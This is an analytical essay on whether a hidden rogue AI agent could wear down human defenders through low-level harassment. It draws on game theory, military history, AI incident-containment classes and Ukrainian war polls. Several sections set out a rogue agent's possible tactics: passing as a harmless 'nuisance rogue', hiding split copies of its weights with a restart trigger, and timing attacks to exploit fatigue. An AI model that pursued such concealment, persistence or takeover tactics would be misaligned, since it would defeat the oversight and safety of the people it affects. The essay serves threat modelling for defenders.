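# Can a Rogue AI Wear Down Defenders Whose Survival Is at Stake?

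## Background: two claims about exhausting a defender

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that pursues its own goals outside anyone's control and works against those who try to stop it. The defenders are the governments, companies and publics that try to contain it, along with the AI tools they direct. Most writing about such agents covers how one might arise or whether it could defeat humanity outright. A narrower question is what an agent could do if it were too weak for that because the defenders had more computers, money, factories and people. It might turn to an exhaustion strategy, which means trying to win by making resistance too costly or tiring to continue, without defeating the other side's forces.

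There are two opposed views on whether a rogue AI could wear down defenders whose survival is at stake. The survival claim is that the attempt must fail, since such people will make any sacrifice to keep going. The harassment claim is that long, ambiguous, low-level trouble makes people less willing to sacrifice, diverts budgets and makes defenders careless, so the high stakes never motivate them to make a full effort.

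The material on this dispute is scattered across military history, game theory, economics, the psychology of attention, computer security and AI safety, and most of it was written about other adversaries. No one has tested either claim on a real rogue AI agent. The closest thing to a measurement is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by the evaluation group METR, which examined the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that those agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission) but could not make them highly robust. It expected their robustness to grow substantially within months.

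### The setting

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A contest of endurance can occur only if regaining control is possible, because otherwise the defenders have already lost. Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidents from adversarial cases, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control. The dispute here concerns adversarial cases in which regaining control is extremely costly but possible.

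Eric Drexler makes the fullest argument that the defenders are stronger. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future of comprehensive AI services, in which people use very capable AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translation, design or monitoring, rather than as one unified agent with goals of its own. Hostile agents can still appear in this future, but they appear late, when civilisation already has AI of comparable power and could mobilise enormous resources for its security. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler expects defensive systems "at scales that make offense pointless".

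Drexler's conclusion holds for a world that has made four preparations. Two happen in advance: design contests between simulated attackers and defenders, and the deployment of well-resourced security services before anyone needs them. The other two, surveillance of what untrustworthy actors could physically do and measures to restrain them, must continue indefinitely. An exhaustion strategy would target these two. Drexler calls the analysis an abstract sketch, and it does not explain how a society would keep such services funded and alert through decades in which little happens.

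### Why exhaustion and not open attack

The German military historian Hans Delbrück divided strategy into annihilation, which seeks to destroy the enemy's forces, and exhaustion, which does not depend on a decisive battle. The American historian Russell Weigley later added that exhaustion usually suits a strategist who lacks the means to overthrow the enemy directly. A rogue AI agent in Drexler's world lacks those means.

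An open attempt at extinction would be hard even for a capable agent. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, worked through the options in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). Firing all of the world's 12,000-odd nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors, and a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000, when a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Vermeer's team thought that a combination of pathogens could come closer, but the agent would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. It would also need control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to carry on without human support, and the ability to recruit human helpers and hide its actions until it had succeeded. Open attack throws the concealment away. (Vermeer considered only complete extinction.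 Seizing permanent control would presumably take less.)

The way defenders would respond gives a weak agent another reason to stay quiet. Gruetzemacher proposes containment measures that scale with the severity of the incident. In Class 0, defenders step up monitoring and isolate particular systems, disrupting at most a single data centre. In Class 1, they cut networks and deny computing power across whole regions. In Class 2, they shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent an existential outcome. Scaling the response makes sense because a mistaken Class 2 shutdown could disrupt food, water and medicine for billions of people, but it also gives agents an incentive to look harmless. Gruetzemacher defines a "nuisance rogue" as a system that resists shutdown and could do significant harm, but lacks the capability or access that would make it hard to contain.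 A more capable agent that passed for a nuisance rogue would draw only a Class 0 response, possibly for years.

But waiting also has disadvantages for a rogue AI, because each incident gives the defenders evidence and they improve their own AI in the meantime. Gruetzemacher notes that systems expecting to be replaced soon may take significant risks, and an agent that is losing ground has strong reason to strike early. So trying to exhaust the defenders makes sense mainly for an agent that can survive for a long time and whose relative position is not worsening too quickly. That condition is hard to meet when AI research is accelerating.

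Thomas Bruscino of the US Army War College, who traces the history of Delbrück's and Weigley's terms in the college's online journal, War Room, thinks the whole division is nonsense, partly because an army can annihilate through attrition and wear down an enemy through annihilation. His objection partly applies here, because on the harassment claim the agent wears the defenders down and then attacks in earnest, which makes exhaustion a stage before the decisive attack. "Exhaustion" is still a useful word for that stage, but it doesn't fully explain how the agent wins.

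### Means, resolve and vigilance

The chapter *Attrition and exhaustion* in Echevarria's book *Military Strategy* distinguishes attrition, which reduces an adversary's physical capacity to fight, from exhaustion, which wears down the willingness to fight. Defenders against a hidden agent also have to notice that an attack is under way. An exhaustion strategy, in the broad sense used here, can therefore target the defenders' means, resolve and vigilance.

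A defender's means are its money, staff and equipment. False bug reports that people generate with language models are already a small example of how software companies' means can be used up. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a model produces a plausible but wrong report in seconds, while a human expert needs hours or days to review it. The paper also cites research that puts the cost of attacking at a thousandth of the cost of defending, with automated filters that catch only about 62 percent of the attacks. At that rate, people would still have to read about 380 of every 1,000 false reports. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) applies similar reasoning to weapons. It argues that the value of AI depends on whether it lowers the cost of damaging an adversary's most valuable assets, and that a small model that guides cheap drones may do that better than a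 much more powerful general one.

Resolve is the readiness to keep accepting losses for a goal one still holds. The Taliban never defeated the American army in the field, but the United States left Afghanistan in 2021, after twenty years, with most of its means to fight intact. Park (2024) analyzes the war using Delbrück's two categories in *Hans Delbrück and the 2001-2021 War in Afghanistan*.

Vigilance is sustained attention to rare signs of danger. The example here has to be hypothetical. Gruetzemacher imagines an agent that, before the defenders contain it, splits up the file of numbers that makes up its model and hides the pieces on consumer devices. It leaves behind a small program that restarts the agent when news reports show the authorities relaxing their measures. Gruetzemacher thinks that a contained agent would probably stay hidden, and that people would be very tempted to switch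 the disabled infrastructure back on. The defenders couldn't tell from months of silence whether they had won or the agent was waiting.

In practice the three overlap. Keeping networks switched off costs money and strains people's patience and attention. But they can fail separately. A fully funded monitoring centre with determined staff can still miss the one alert that mattered, and a legislature can lose interest and cut the centre's funding while its staff are still vigilant. High stakes might protect one of the three and do little for another, so evidence about wartime resolve, for example, cannot settle what would happen to vigilance.

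### The survival claim

A conflict has existential stakes when losing it would mean extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly defines existential risk in terms of the extinction of humanity or an unrecoverable decline in its potential to thrive, and *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) adopts his definition. Willingness to pay, a term from economics, is the most that a person or society would give up to lower a risk by a stated amount.

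1. Losing to the rogue AI agent would be final. There would be no later round in which to recover.
2. The defenders know this.
3. Willingness to pay rises with the stakes, and when survival is at stake it approaches everything the defenders have.
4. The people who pay for the defence are the people who would die or lose control of their future, so they cannot save themselves by withdrawing.
5. Therefore the defenders go on paying, and the attempt to exhaust them fails.

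The conclusion also depends on the setting, in which the defenders have more resources than the agent. Without that advantage, even defenders with unlimited resolve could run out of resources before the agent did.

The reasoning resembles Andrew Mack's theory of why large powers lose small wars. As Arreguín-Toft (2001) summarises that theory, one can derive each side's resolve in advance from the structure of the conflict. On this reasoning, Afghanistan is weak evidence against the claim, because Americans who tired of the war could go home to a country that the Taliban had no prospect of conquering. Gruetzemacher's Class 2 measures fit the third premise well, since they include the option of a government shutting down its own power grid to stop an agent. But a plan to do this does not show that any government would carry it out.

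The fourth premise is weaker than it looks, because "the defenders" are many governments, companies and households, and each could hope that someone else will pay. But the argument depends most on the second premise, which requires people to know they are in this kind of conflict while they are deciding what to spend on it.

### The harassment claim

The rival argument starts from that condition.

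1. Harassment is ambiguous. An outage or an intrusion could be the work of a rogue AI agent, a criminal or a foreign state, or it could be an ordinary fault.
2. Each incident, taken alone, looks minor.
3. The costs of responding accumulate, and so do false alarms, which are costly responses to signs of danger that turn out to be harmless.
4. Attention and budgets move to problems that look more pressing.
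5. Therefore a serious attack, when it comes, meets a weakened defence.

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory support two of these premises. They warn that AI could produce attacks that are very difficult to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks. They also observe a historical "deep reluctance" to spend scarce resources in advance on threats that may never materialise. This is a general remark about defence planning, made without data, so it makes the fourth premise plausible but does not show how far budgets would fall.

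Two psychological terms describe how the third premise could lead to the fourth. Habituation means that people respond less to a signal after meeting it many times without consequence. Security fatigue is weariness with the demands of staying safe, and it leads people to become resigned, avoid decisions or neglect precautions. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found it among ordinary computer users. The agent would not need either effect to be universal. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) restates an old rule of computer security, that attackers need to succeed only once while defenders must succeed continuously.

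The idea in AI safety closest to the harassment claim is Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis. Kasirzadeh contrasts it with the usual picture of a sudden, decisive takeover, and argues that many smaller AI-driven disruptions could weaken institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse, even if nobody intends it. The harassment claim adds an adversary that chooses the disruptions and times the final one, which should make the process faster. But the defenders could discover this adversary, and a society may respond quite differently to its troubles if it knows an enemy is causing them.

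That possibility is the main difficulty for the harassment claim. A warning shot is an AI incident that does limited harm and might prompt action before a fatal one. Any act of harassment could be a warning shot. If people recognise it as one, they learn from the agent's own attack that losing would be final, which is the second premise of the survival claim. The agent's strategy therefore depends on incidents that wear the defenders down but from which they learn very little.

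A little arithmetic shows how both claims can start from the same stakes and end so far apart. Suppose a precaution costs *c*, and the defenders believe that it lowers their probability of losing by *r*. If losing would cost them *L*, the precaution is worth its price when

*c* < *r* × *L*.

The survival claim relies on *L*, which is enormous and which harassment doesn't change. The harassment claim concerns people's estimate of *r* after, say, forty incidents that came to nothing. With a large enough *L*, even a very small *r* justifies a great deal of spending, but people who round *r* down to zero will conclude that no spending is justified, however large *L* is. The inequality also covers only what defenders decide to buy, and a tired analyst can still close the wrong alert even when they pay for the monitoring in full.

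## Why high stakes should outlast attrition

Some of the best support for the survival claim comes from wars in which insurgents wore down a stronger enemy. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Mack (1975) asked how insurgents had beaten great powers after 1945 in places such as Indochina, Algeria and Vietnam. France and the United States lost the political support to keep fighting while they still had plenty of soldiers. The defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 broke France's will to keep fighting in Indochina, but only 3 percent of the French forces there took part in the battle. At the peak of the ground war in Vietnam, the United States had sent less than a quarter of one percent of its population.

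Mack traces this to what each side stood to lose. The insurgents had no means of invading France or the United States, so the war was "total" for them and "limited" for the great power. In a limited war, the army competes with public welfare and everything else a government pays for. Casualties and taxes make people at home argue over whether the war is worth fighting, and the argument itself does further damage to the country. In a total war, he thinks, nobody would argue about "guns or butter", because guns would automatically come first. His example is Britain's war against the Nazis, when the country suspended elections and formed a coalition government.

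Defenders against a rogue AI agent would have both the insurgents' stakes and the great power's resources, which none of the insurgents in these wars had. The white settlers of Rhodesia and South Africa, whom Mack discusses, came closer because they had a survival stake of their own. He expected them to be more formidable than the much stronger colonial powers, since hardly anything would restrain their use of force. White rule still ended in Rhodesia in 1980 and in South Africa in 1994, though the settlers faced the end of their rule, not extinction.

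On this theory, both sides can mobilise fully when both are fighting for survival. An agent that the defenders intend to delete may be fighting for survival too, and if so, it would have no reason to lose interest as France and the United States did. But this probably helps the defenders more than the agent. Mack thinks that full mobilisation removes the political limits on using conventional strength, and the defenders have more of that strength here. Deletion might also matter less to an agent than death does to a person. An agent with other copies in hiding could lose one with little harm to its goals.

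The theory has a condition that the survival claim also needs. Following the sociologist Lewis Coser, Mack holds that an outside threat unites a society only if people recognise it as a threat to all of them. What counts politically is what people believe to be at stake, whether or not they are right. The same point creates a problem for the agent, though. The insurgents had to impose costs steadily and be *seen* to be undefeated, because their attacks mattered only once they had set people in the great power against each other. A hidden agent can't do this. If nobody knows that there is a war, nobody campaigns to end it, and the agent has to hope that people stop paying for some other reason. (Arreguín-Toft explains the same wars by how the two sides' strategies interact, and gives interests much less weight.)

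### The war of attrition game

Game theorists study contests of endurance with a model called the war of attrition. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced it in 1974 to analyse conflicts between animals (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988, *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*), and economists later applied it to price wars and bargaining. Two sides compete for a prize worth *V* to whichever wins it, and each spends *c* in every period that the contest lasts. The first to quit loses, and neither side gets back what it has spent.

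An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side would gain by departing alone. In one equilibrium of this game both sides quit at random, each with some fixed chance per period. The economist Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, derives those chances from the fact that a side will randomise only if it is indifferent between quitting now and waiting a little longer. Take the attacker. Waiting for a short time *dt* costs it *c* × *dt*. If the defender quits at rate *q*, there is a chance of *q* × *dt* that the attacker wins its prize during that time. The cost and the expected gain balance when

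*c* × *dt* = *V* (attacker) × *q* (defender) × *dt*,

which gives

*q* (defender) = *c* / *V* (attacker).

The same steps for the defender give *q* (attacker) = *c* / *V* (defender). Each side's quitting rate therefore depends on how much the *other* side values winning.

Suppose that the prize is worth 1,000 to the defender and 10 to the attacker, and that each loses 1 per period of fighting. The defender quits at a rate of 1/10, or 0.1, per period, and the attacker at a rate of 1/1,000, or 0.001. The chance that the defender quits first is 0.1 / 0.101, or about 99 percent. If the prize's value to the defender doubles to 2,000, the attacker's quitting rate halves and the defender becomes even more likely to quit first.

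This result is the reverse of the survival claim, and the arithmetic is correct. The contest lasts 9.9 periods on average, so each side expects to spend 9.9. The attacker has a 99 percent chance of a prize worth 10, and the defender has a 1 percent chance of a prize worth 1,000. Each side therefore also expects to win 9.9, and neither could do better by quitting at once or by holding out longer.

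Each side's quitting rate is the rate that keeps its opponent indifferent between fighting on and quitting. The result looks perverse because these rates are easily mistaken for measures of resolve. An attacker that cares little about winning will stay in the contest only if the defender is quite likely to quit soon, so both sides fight in equilibrium only if the defender quits readily. The model gives the defender no motive to do so. Levin calls the result odd, and Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, calls it implausible.

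The game also has simpler equilibria. In one, the defender plans never to quit and the attacker, expecting this, quits at once. In another, the roles are reversed, and people surrender everything at the start to an attacker that barely wants it. A side that plans to fight forever never has to do so if the other gives in immediately, so the basic model can't rule out either equilibrium. Biologists preferred a rule that Parker proposed in 1974, under which the contestant with the lower ratio of *V* to *c* withdraws. But Nalebuff and Riley (1985) showed that when each side knows only its own valuation, there is a continuum of equilibria, so high stakes alone don't determine who wins.

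### How a few players who never quit change the result

A small doubt about the opponent can narrow a war of attrition to a single equilibrium. In *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1986) gave each player some chance of following a fixed "irrational" strategy. For some choices of these strategies, the only equilibrium is for the weaker player (the more impatient one, for example) to concede immediately. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) studied two people dividing a sum of money, either of whom might be obstinate and never lower their demand. Once both have made their demands, the bargaining becomes a war of attrition, again with only one equilibrium.

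The example above shows how much difference this makes. Let there be a 1 percent chance for each side that it will never quit. The longer a side fights on, the more likely it is that it belongs to the type that never will. A defender that would otherwise quit at a rate of 0.1 per period removes all doubt after about 46 periods. An attacker that would otherwise quit at 0.001 needs about 4,600. But an ordinary attacker has no reason to continue once it is sure that the defender will never stop, so it can't spread its quitting over thousands of periods. In equilibrium, doubt about both sides must run out at the same moment. The only way to arrange this is for the attacker to quit at the very start with a probability, by the formula in Levin's notes, of

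1 − 0.01 × 0.01^(−0.01) ≈ 0.99.

The exponent comes from the two sides' ratios of cost to value, 0.001 and 0.1. With these ratios, a 1 percent doubt on each side makes the attacker give up at once 99 percent of the time, whereas without that doubt the defender loses 99 percent of the time. The defender's persistence is now convincing because of the high quitting rate that earlier looked like weakness.

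There is some laboratory evidence that people behave roughly this way. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) had volunteers play Abreu and Gul's game and found that they imitated the obstinate types. Ramos-Mercado applies the idea to war in *Reasons for Peace*. In that model, the weaker side concedes at the outset to avoid fighting, and if it doesn't, attrition continues until rare news arrives from the battlefield.

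These results support the survival claim, but only under conditions that a rogue AI agent might not meet. Abreu and Gul count a player as stronger if it is more likely to be obstinate, and by that measure the agent could easily be the stronger side. Software with a fixed goal may be more likely than an elected government to be a player that never quits. Gieczewski points out that if one side has even a tiny chance of being such a player and the other has none, the second must surrender immediately.

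Uncertainty about what the agent wants could also hurt the defenders. In *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt, 2005), each side knows how much it values the prize but only the likely range of its opponent's valuation. Under a very small disturbance, such as a slight chance that a player is unable to quit, the side that *seems* weaker almost always leaves at once, even when it values the prize more. The side that seems stronger is the one more likely to have an extremely high valuation, which may not be the one with the higher average. People's interest in their own survival is fairly well understood, but an AI's goals might be anything, so an agent whose typical valuation is low could still count as the stronger side because of a small chance that it wants to win very badly. The result weakens if the disturbance is larger, and it assumes that both sides agree on the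 odds, which real defenders and a real agent probably wouldn't.

Gieczewski's model produces the sensible outcome without any obstinate players. The costs of fighting shift at random over time, both sides see them shift, and each surrenders when conditions become bad enough for it. If the shifts are very slow, the side with the higher prize or the lower cost wins immediately. A rogue agent would hide as much of its condition as it could, so the defenders would not see its costs shift, as the model requires them to.

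### Cheap attacks

All these comparisons depend on the ratio of stakes to costs, and the example gave both sides the same costs. The research on false bug reports described earlier put the cost of attacking at a thousandth of the cost of defending. If that held here, the attacker's cost would fall to 0.001 per period. Its ratio of value to cost would rise from 10 to 10,000, ten times the defender's, even though the defender has a hundred times as much at stake. With the same 1 percent chance of never quitting on each side, the defender, rather than the attacker, would give in at the start with a probability of about 98 percent.

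A long conflict also doesn't strain an AI agent in the same way as it does people. It answers to no voters, its attention may not flag, and a dormant copy on a storage drive uses no electricity. In these models, patience makes a side stronger, which puts a government that faces an election every few years at a disadvantage against a program that can wait.

But harassment risks discovery, which may be the agent's largest cost. Suppose that each period of activity brings a 1 percent chance that the defenders find and delete the agent, and that it would lose as much from deletion as it would gain from victory. Its expected cost per period is then 1 percent of *V*, so its ratio of value to cost is 100 however large *V* is. A greater desire to survive doesn't make the agent stronger, because it also has more to lose each time it acts. Against a defender with a ratio of 1,000, the agent is the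 weaker side as long as its chance of discovery stays above 0.1 percent per period. High stakes therefore protect the defenders only if they can also detect the agent. Staying dormant would lower the agent's risk of discovery, but it would also stop the agent from wearing the defenders down.

### The value of not having lost yet

The basic game also assumes that the contest only harms each side while it lasts, and that a side gains nothing from not having lost yet. That is reasonable for two companies in a price war, but people holding off extinction stay alive in the meantime, which is a large advantage for the defenders that the game leaves out.

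Agastya and McAfee (2006), in *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, cite Mack's cases and note that standard models fit badly when one side is fighting for its existence and the other would survive a defeat. In their own model, both sides prefer winning to an unresolved contest and an unresolved contest to losing.

This removes the defenders' reason to quit. Let *b* be the value to them of another period of life and freedom, compared with what they would have after losing, and let *c* be what they give up to defend themselves for that period. If *b* is greater than *c*, they do better by holding out for another period, even if they are certain that the agent will never stop. If *b* is 50 and *c* is 1, they come out 49 ahead each period. In Levin's notes, the players who never quit are those who gain by continuing, and these defenders are rational and fit that description. Their decision doesn't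 depend on the agent doubting their resolve or on how few resources it needs to attack.

To exhaust such defenders, the agent would have to make the defence more costly than defeat. Low-level harassment could hardly do that if defeat meant extinction. It might do so if people expected to live comfortably under the agent's control, because *b* would then be only the value of governing themselves, and they would disagree about how much that is worth. Mack describes a similar division in occupied Europe. Until the war turned against Germany, most people found surrender more practical than resistance, and Communists, for whom surrender meant extermination, often led the resistance. (Even for extinction there may be limits to what people will pay, which a later section takes up.)

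A distant danger also motivates less than a near one. Agastya and McAfee treat a war as a tug of war, in which a side has to win a series of battles to reach its goal, and they discount later outcomes. If an outcome loses a tenth of its weight for each battle before it, a loss of 1,000 that is twenty battles away counts for only about 122. In some of their equilibria, neither side makes any effort along a stretch in the middle of the field, and the contest stops there. A rogue agent would presumably want to keep the defenders in that stretch. In the model nothing changes while both sides rest, but an agent in hiding could use a lull to copy itself or acquire computing power.

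### Why the defenders could not buy peace

Tired defenders might consider paying the agent to stop. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that because fighting is wasteful, there is, under very broad conditions, some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. He finds essentially two reasons why rational opponents might fail to reach it. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the agreement.

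The second problem is worst when a concession makes the other side stronger. Powell (2006) gives the examples of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the Six Day War, where control of the disputed territory would affect the next round of bargaining. Almost anything a rogue agent might ask for would have a similar effect. More computing power, wider network access or more time would improve its position in a later attack. Rapid AI progress could also produce the large, fast shifts in power that make such bargains break down. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, gives this as one reason to expect trouble between states racing to build superintelligence.

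Conceding to stop the harassment could be a bad bargain for the defenders. Suppose, for illustration, that defeat would be a loss of 1,000 to them and each period of harassment is a loss of 1. A concession that raises the agent's chance of eventual victory by three percentage points is then an expected loss of 30, so it is worth making only if the agent stays quiet for more than 30 periods. No court or ally could hold the agent to that, and it could start again the next day from a stronger position. The defenders have a commitment problem too, because the agent would have good reason to expect them to delete it as soon as they could, whatever they had promised.

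So a defender that understands its position shouldn't expect concessions to bring safety, which removes one of the usual ways long conflicts end. There may be exceptions. Gieczewski finds that a partial concession can be worthwhile if it reduces the opponent's incentive to fight by more than it reduces the conceder's own. An agent might gain a lot from being allowed to run on an isolated machine, while people might give up little by allowing it. But the isolation would have to hold without the agent's cooperation, and an agent contained that way is no longer really a rogue.

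The commitment problem is a reason to refuse a deal, but an agent can harass defenders without offering one. If it never announces itself, it makes no demands that they could refuse. A legislature that cuts a monitoring budget after several quiet years concedes something to the agent without knowing there was anyone to bargain with.

### What the models assume about the defenders

The legislature's mistake couldn't happen in the models, because both players know they are in a contest. Abreu and Gul also assume that each side's patience and the odds of its being obstinate are common knowledge. Real defenders might see only a run of unexplained faults. If they think there is a 1 percent chance that a rogue agent is causing the faults, a prize worth 1,000 is worth only 10 to them in expectation, the same as it was to the attacker in the example. They then have no advantage in stakes, even though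 they want to survive as much as before.

The models also treat each side as a single decision-maker. Mack doubts that a threatened society is so unified, since occupation is much worse for some groups than for others. Defence against a rogue agent would protect everyone, including those who contributed nothing, and economists analyse that situation as a war of attrition too, this time among the defenders, with each waiting for someone else to volunteer. Levin compares them to penguins waiting on the ice for one to jump in and find out whether there are sharks. In his version, where one volunteer is enough, a player with a given dislike of volunteering waits nine times as long in a group of ten as in a pair. A larger group is also more likely to include someone who doesn't mind going first, so the total delay doesn't necessarily grow. But the players may delay even when all of them would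 be far better off if one acted at once.

In the basic game, quitting is a single, visible act that ends the contest for both sides. A defence can instead fade gradually. If its budget shrinks by 3 percent a year, it will lose almost half its funding over twenty years without anyone deciding to surrender. The agent's exit is just as hard to see. Myatt describes a variant in which a player sometimes fails to notice that the other has quit and keeps fighting until the time it had planned to stop. Defenders who had beaten a rogue agent could likewise keep up their defence after it was gone, and if they set a date for standing down, a hidden agent could wait for it.

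## How long societies endure wars for survival

People fighting off an invader know they are under attack and have a fair idea of what defeat would mean, so their wars are the best available test of resolve by itself. If people give up under those conditions, the survival claim is doubtful even without the added problems of hidden attackers and false alarms.

### Do the stakes decide who wins?

Rosen (1972), in *War power and the willingness to suffer*, separated two sources of power in war: a side's ability to harm its enemy and its willingness to suffer harm. Political scientists call this willingness cost tolerance. A weak side with enough of it can win by accepting losses for longer than the stronger side will. Vietnam is an extreme case. Mueller (1980), in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, estimated that the communist side lost 2.5 to 3 percent of its population in battle,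 a share that very few countries had reached in any war since 1816. American commanders had expected the communist side to stop fighting well before that.

Willingness to endure losses matters more for some war aims than for others. Sullivan (2007), in *War Aims and War Outcomes*, studied 122 wars and military interventions by major powers after 1945. A major power can achieve some aims by force alone, such as seizing territory or removing a government. Other aims require the weaker side to change its behaviour, and it can refuse for as long as it is willing to take the punishment. Major powers failed more often at these aims. Sullivan argues that they could judge an enemy's armed strength in advance much better than its resolve, so they underestimated what winning would take.

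An exhaustion strategy likewise depends on the defenders' behaviour, since it works only if they stop paying for defence or stop watching for attacks. Sullivan's result is therefore reassuring for them during the harassment, but less so about the serious attack that is supposed to follow, which might succeed by force alone.

Arreguín-Toft argues against Mack that stakes can't explain the historical record. His *How the Weak Win Wars* compares 200 wars fought between 1800 and 2003. In each, one side was at least five times as strong as the other, measured by its armed forces multiplied by its population, even after he halved the stronger side's total to allow for its other commitments. The stronger side won 71.5 percent of these wars, but its success rate fell from 88.2 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 48.8 percent in the second half of the twentieth. People resisting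 conquest in 1840 usually lost, though they presumably had as much at stake as people resisting it in 1960.

His own explanation is strategy. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare, attacks the enemy's will to fight. In his 2001 article, strong sides won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same kind of strategy, and weak sides won 63 percent of those in which the strategies differed. Sorting a whole war into one of two kinds takes a good deal of judgement, however. On this account, a rogue AI agent would do best to wear down people's patience while they prepared for an open attack. High stakes wouldn't stop the defenders from preparing for the wrong kind of attack, and might even encourage it, because an open attack is more frightening.

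McNerney, Connable and colleagues at RAND (2018) searched more widely for what keeps a country in a war. For *Will to Fight*, they read 103 articles, reports and book chapters and recorded which of 42 variables each one treated as influential. Popular support, civil-military relations, the character of the armed forces and the style of government came up most often. The stakes were one of the 42 variables but not among the most frequent. This is weak evidence against the survival claim, because the count measures how often scholars treat a variable as influential rather than how much it matters.

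The team's distinction between three degrees of will to fight is more useful here. A country with an unconditional will keeps fighting whatever happens, as Germany did in the Second World War. A country with a conditional will fights on or stops depending on events at the front. Germans in the First World War began to press for peace once they concluded that their army could no longer win. A country with a weak will gives up after its first setbacks, as Argentina did in the Falklands.

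Some societies stop fighting even when their survival is at stake, contrary to what the survival claim assumes. Denmark did so within hours of the German invasion in 1940, when it had almost no chance of holding out. Arreguín-Toft's comparison easily misses such cases because it includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, and a country that surrenders at once doesn't suffer that many. Studies of long wars therefore overrepresent societies that chose to endure. Hopelessness is less of a danger for defenders who are stronger than the agent, but only if they believe they are stronger.

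### Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine is the main current case. Re: Russia's *Between The Inevitable and The Unreliable* (2026) reports that in January 2026, 28 percent of Ukrainians thought Russia was trying to exterminate them physically, and another 41 percent thought it wanted to destroy their state and nation. So nearly 70 percent saw the war as a fight for survival, though most of them meant the survival of their nation, not of every person in it.

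Throughout the war, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) has asked Ukrainians how much longer they are ready to endure it. The share answering "as long as necessary" was 71 percent in May 2022 and 73 percent in February 2024, according to Gwara Media's *73% of Ukrainians ready to endure war with Russia*. The first clear drop came later, to 63 percent in October 2024 and 57 percent in December, according to Balachuk (2025) in *Poll reveals fewer Ukrainians willing to bear burden of war*. Ukrainska Pravda's *Number of people ready to endure war* (2025) reports that the share was 54 percent in March 2025 and rose to 60 percent by early June.

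The swings in 2026 were larger. The share of Ukrainians willing to endure the war began the year at 65 percent (Ukrainska Pravda, *Fewer Ukrainians now believe war will end in first half of 2026*, 2026) and was 54 percent by early March (UNN, *Every second Ukrainian is ready to endure the war*, 2026). It fell to 48 percent in April, the lowest figure of the war, then recovered to 61 percent by the start of August. Aris (2026), in *Ukrainians' willingness to endure the war rebounds to 61%, KIIS poll finds*, connects the low point with a spring of visible war fatigue that included a riot against conscription in Lviv.

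KIIS ran its latest survey from 21 November to 2 December 2026, with 1,026 respondents. Grushetskyi (2026), in *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace*, reports that 55 percent were ready to endure the war as long as necessary, down from 62–63 percent in October. The share who would endure it for half a year at most rose from 21 to 24 percent, which is within the margin of error. The undecided share rose more, from 11–13 percent to 18 percent.

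Grushetskyi, who directs KIIS, suggests that Russian attacks on civilians, political events and the onset of winter with its power cuts may explain the fall. He considers the fall "not critical" given how intense the attacks were. Winter can't be the whole explanation, because the share had risen to 65 percent in January 2026, in the coldest weeks of the previous winter and under heavy air attack. The rise in the undecided is easier to interpret, because a very similar rise, from 12 to 18 percent, happened at the end of 2024. Willingness to endure fell a little further then before it recovered. Even so, some of the undecided may have had enough and not want to tell an interviewer.

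The share fell by 16 points between the spring of 2022 and the end of 2026, but with such large movements in both directions that the series looks little like a gradual decline. It fell by 17 points from January to April 2026, then regained 13 of them by August. Had the fall continued at the same rate, the share would have reached zero by early 2027.

People's willingness to endure also didn't depend only on expecting the war to end soon. Ukrainska Pravda reports that in the autumn of 2025, 33 percent expected the war to be over by the middle of 2026. By January only 20 percent did, yet willingness to endure had risen slightly. Belief that resistance can work may matter more. In both January and August 2026, 77 percent thought Ukraine could still resist effectively, and only 12 percent thought further resistance was hopeless. These polls don't show whether the will to fight is, in RAND's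 terms, unconditional or conditional with its condition still met.

Poverty made less difference than one might expect. In December 2024, Balachuk reports, 51 percent of respondents with low incomes were ready to endure as long as necessary, compared with 70 percent of those with high incomes. KIIS also asks people how they are coping, and in the latest survey 9 percent answered that their hardship was already impossible to bear, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Готових терпіти війну стільки, скільки потрібно, стало менше*. In 2020, before the full-scale invasion, 34 percent had given that answer to Ukraine's Institute of Sociology. The comparison is imperfect because different organisations ran the surveys and many of the people who found life unbearable may have left the country since. Even so, the answers give little sign that the population is close to its limit.

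### Why another poll looks so different

The American polling company Gallup asks Ukrainians whether their country should fight until it wins or negotiate an end to the war as soon as possible. Within three years, the more common answer changed from fighting to negotiating, and Gallup reported the 2025 results in *Ukrainian Support for War Effort Collapses* (2025). The table shows Gallup's results beside those of the KIIS survey closest in date.

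| Year | Gallup: fight until victory | Gallup: negotiate as soon as possible | KIIS: endure as long as necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 73% | 22% | 71% (May) |
| 2023 | 63% | 27% | 73% (December) |
| 2024 | 38% | 52% | 63% (October) |
| 2025 | 24% | 69% | 60% (May–June) |
| 2026 | 24% | 66% | 48% (April) |

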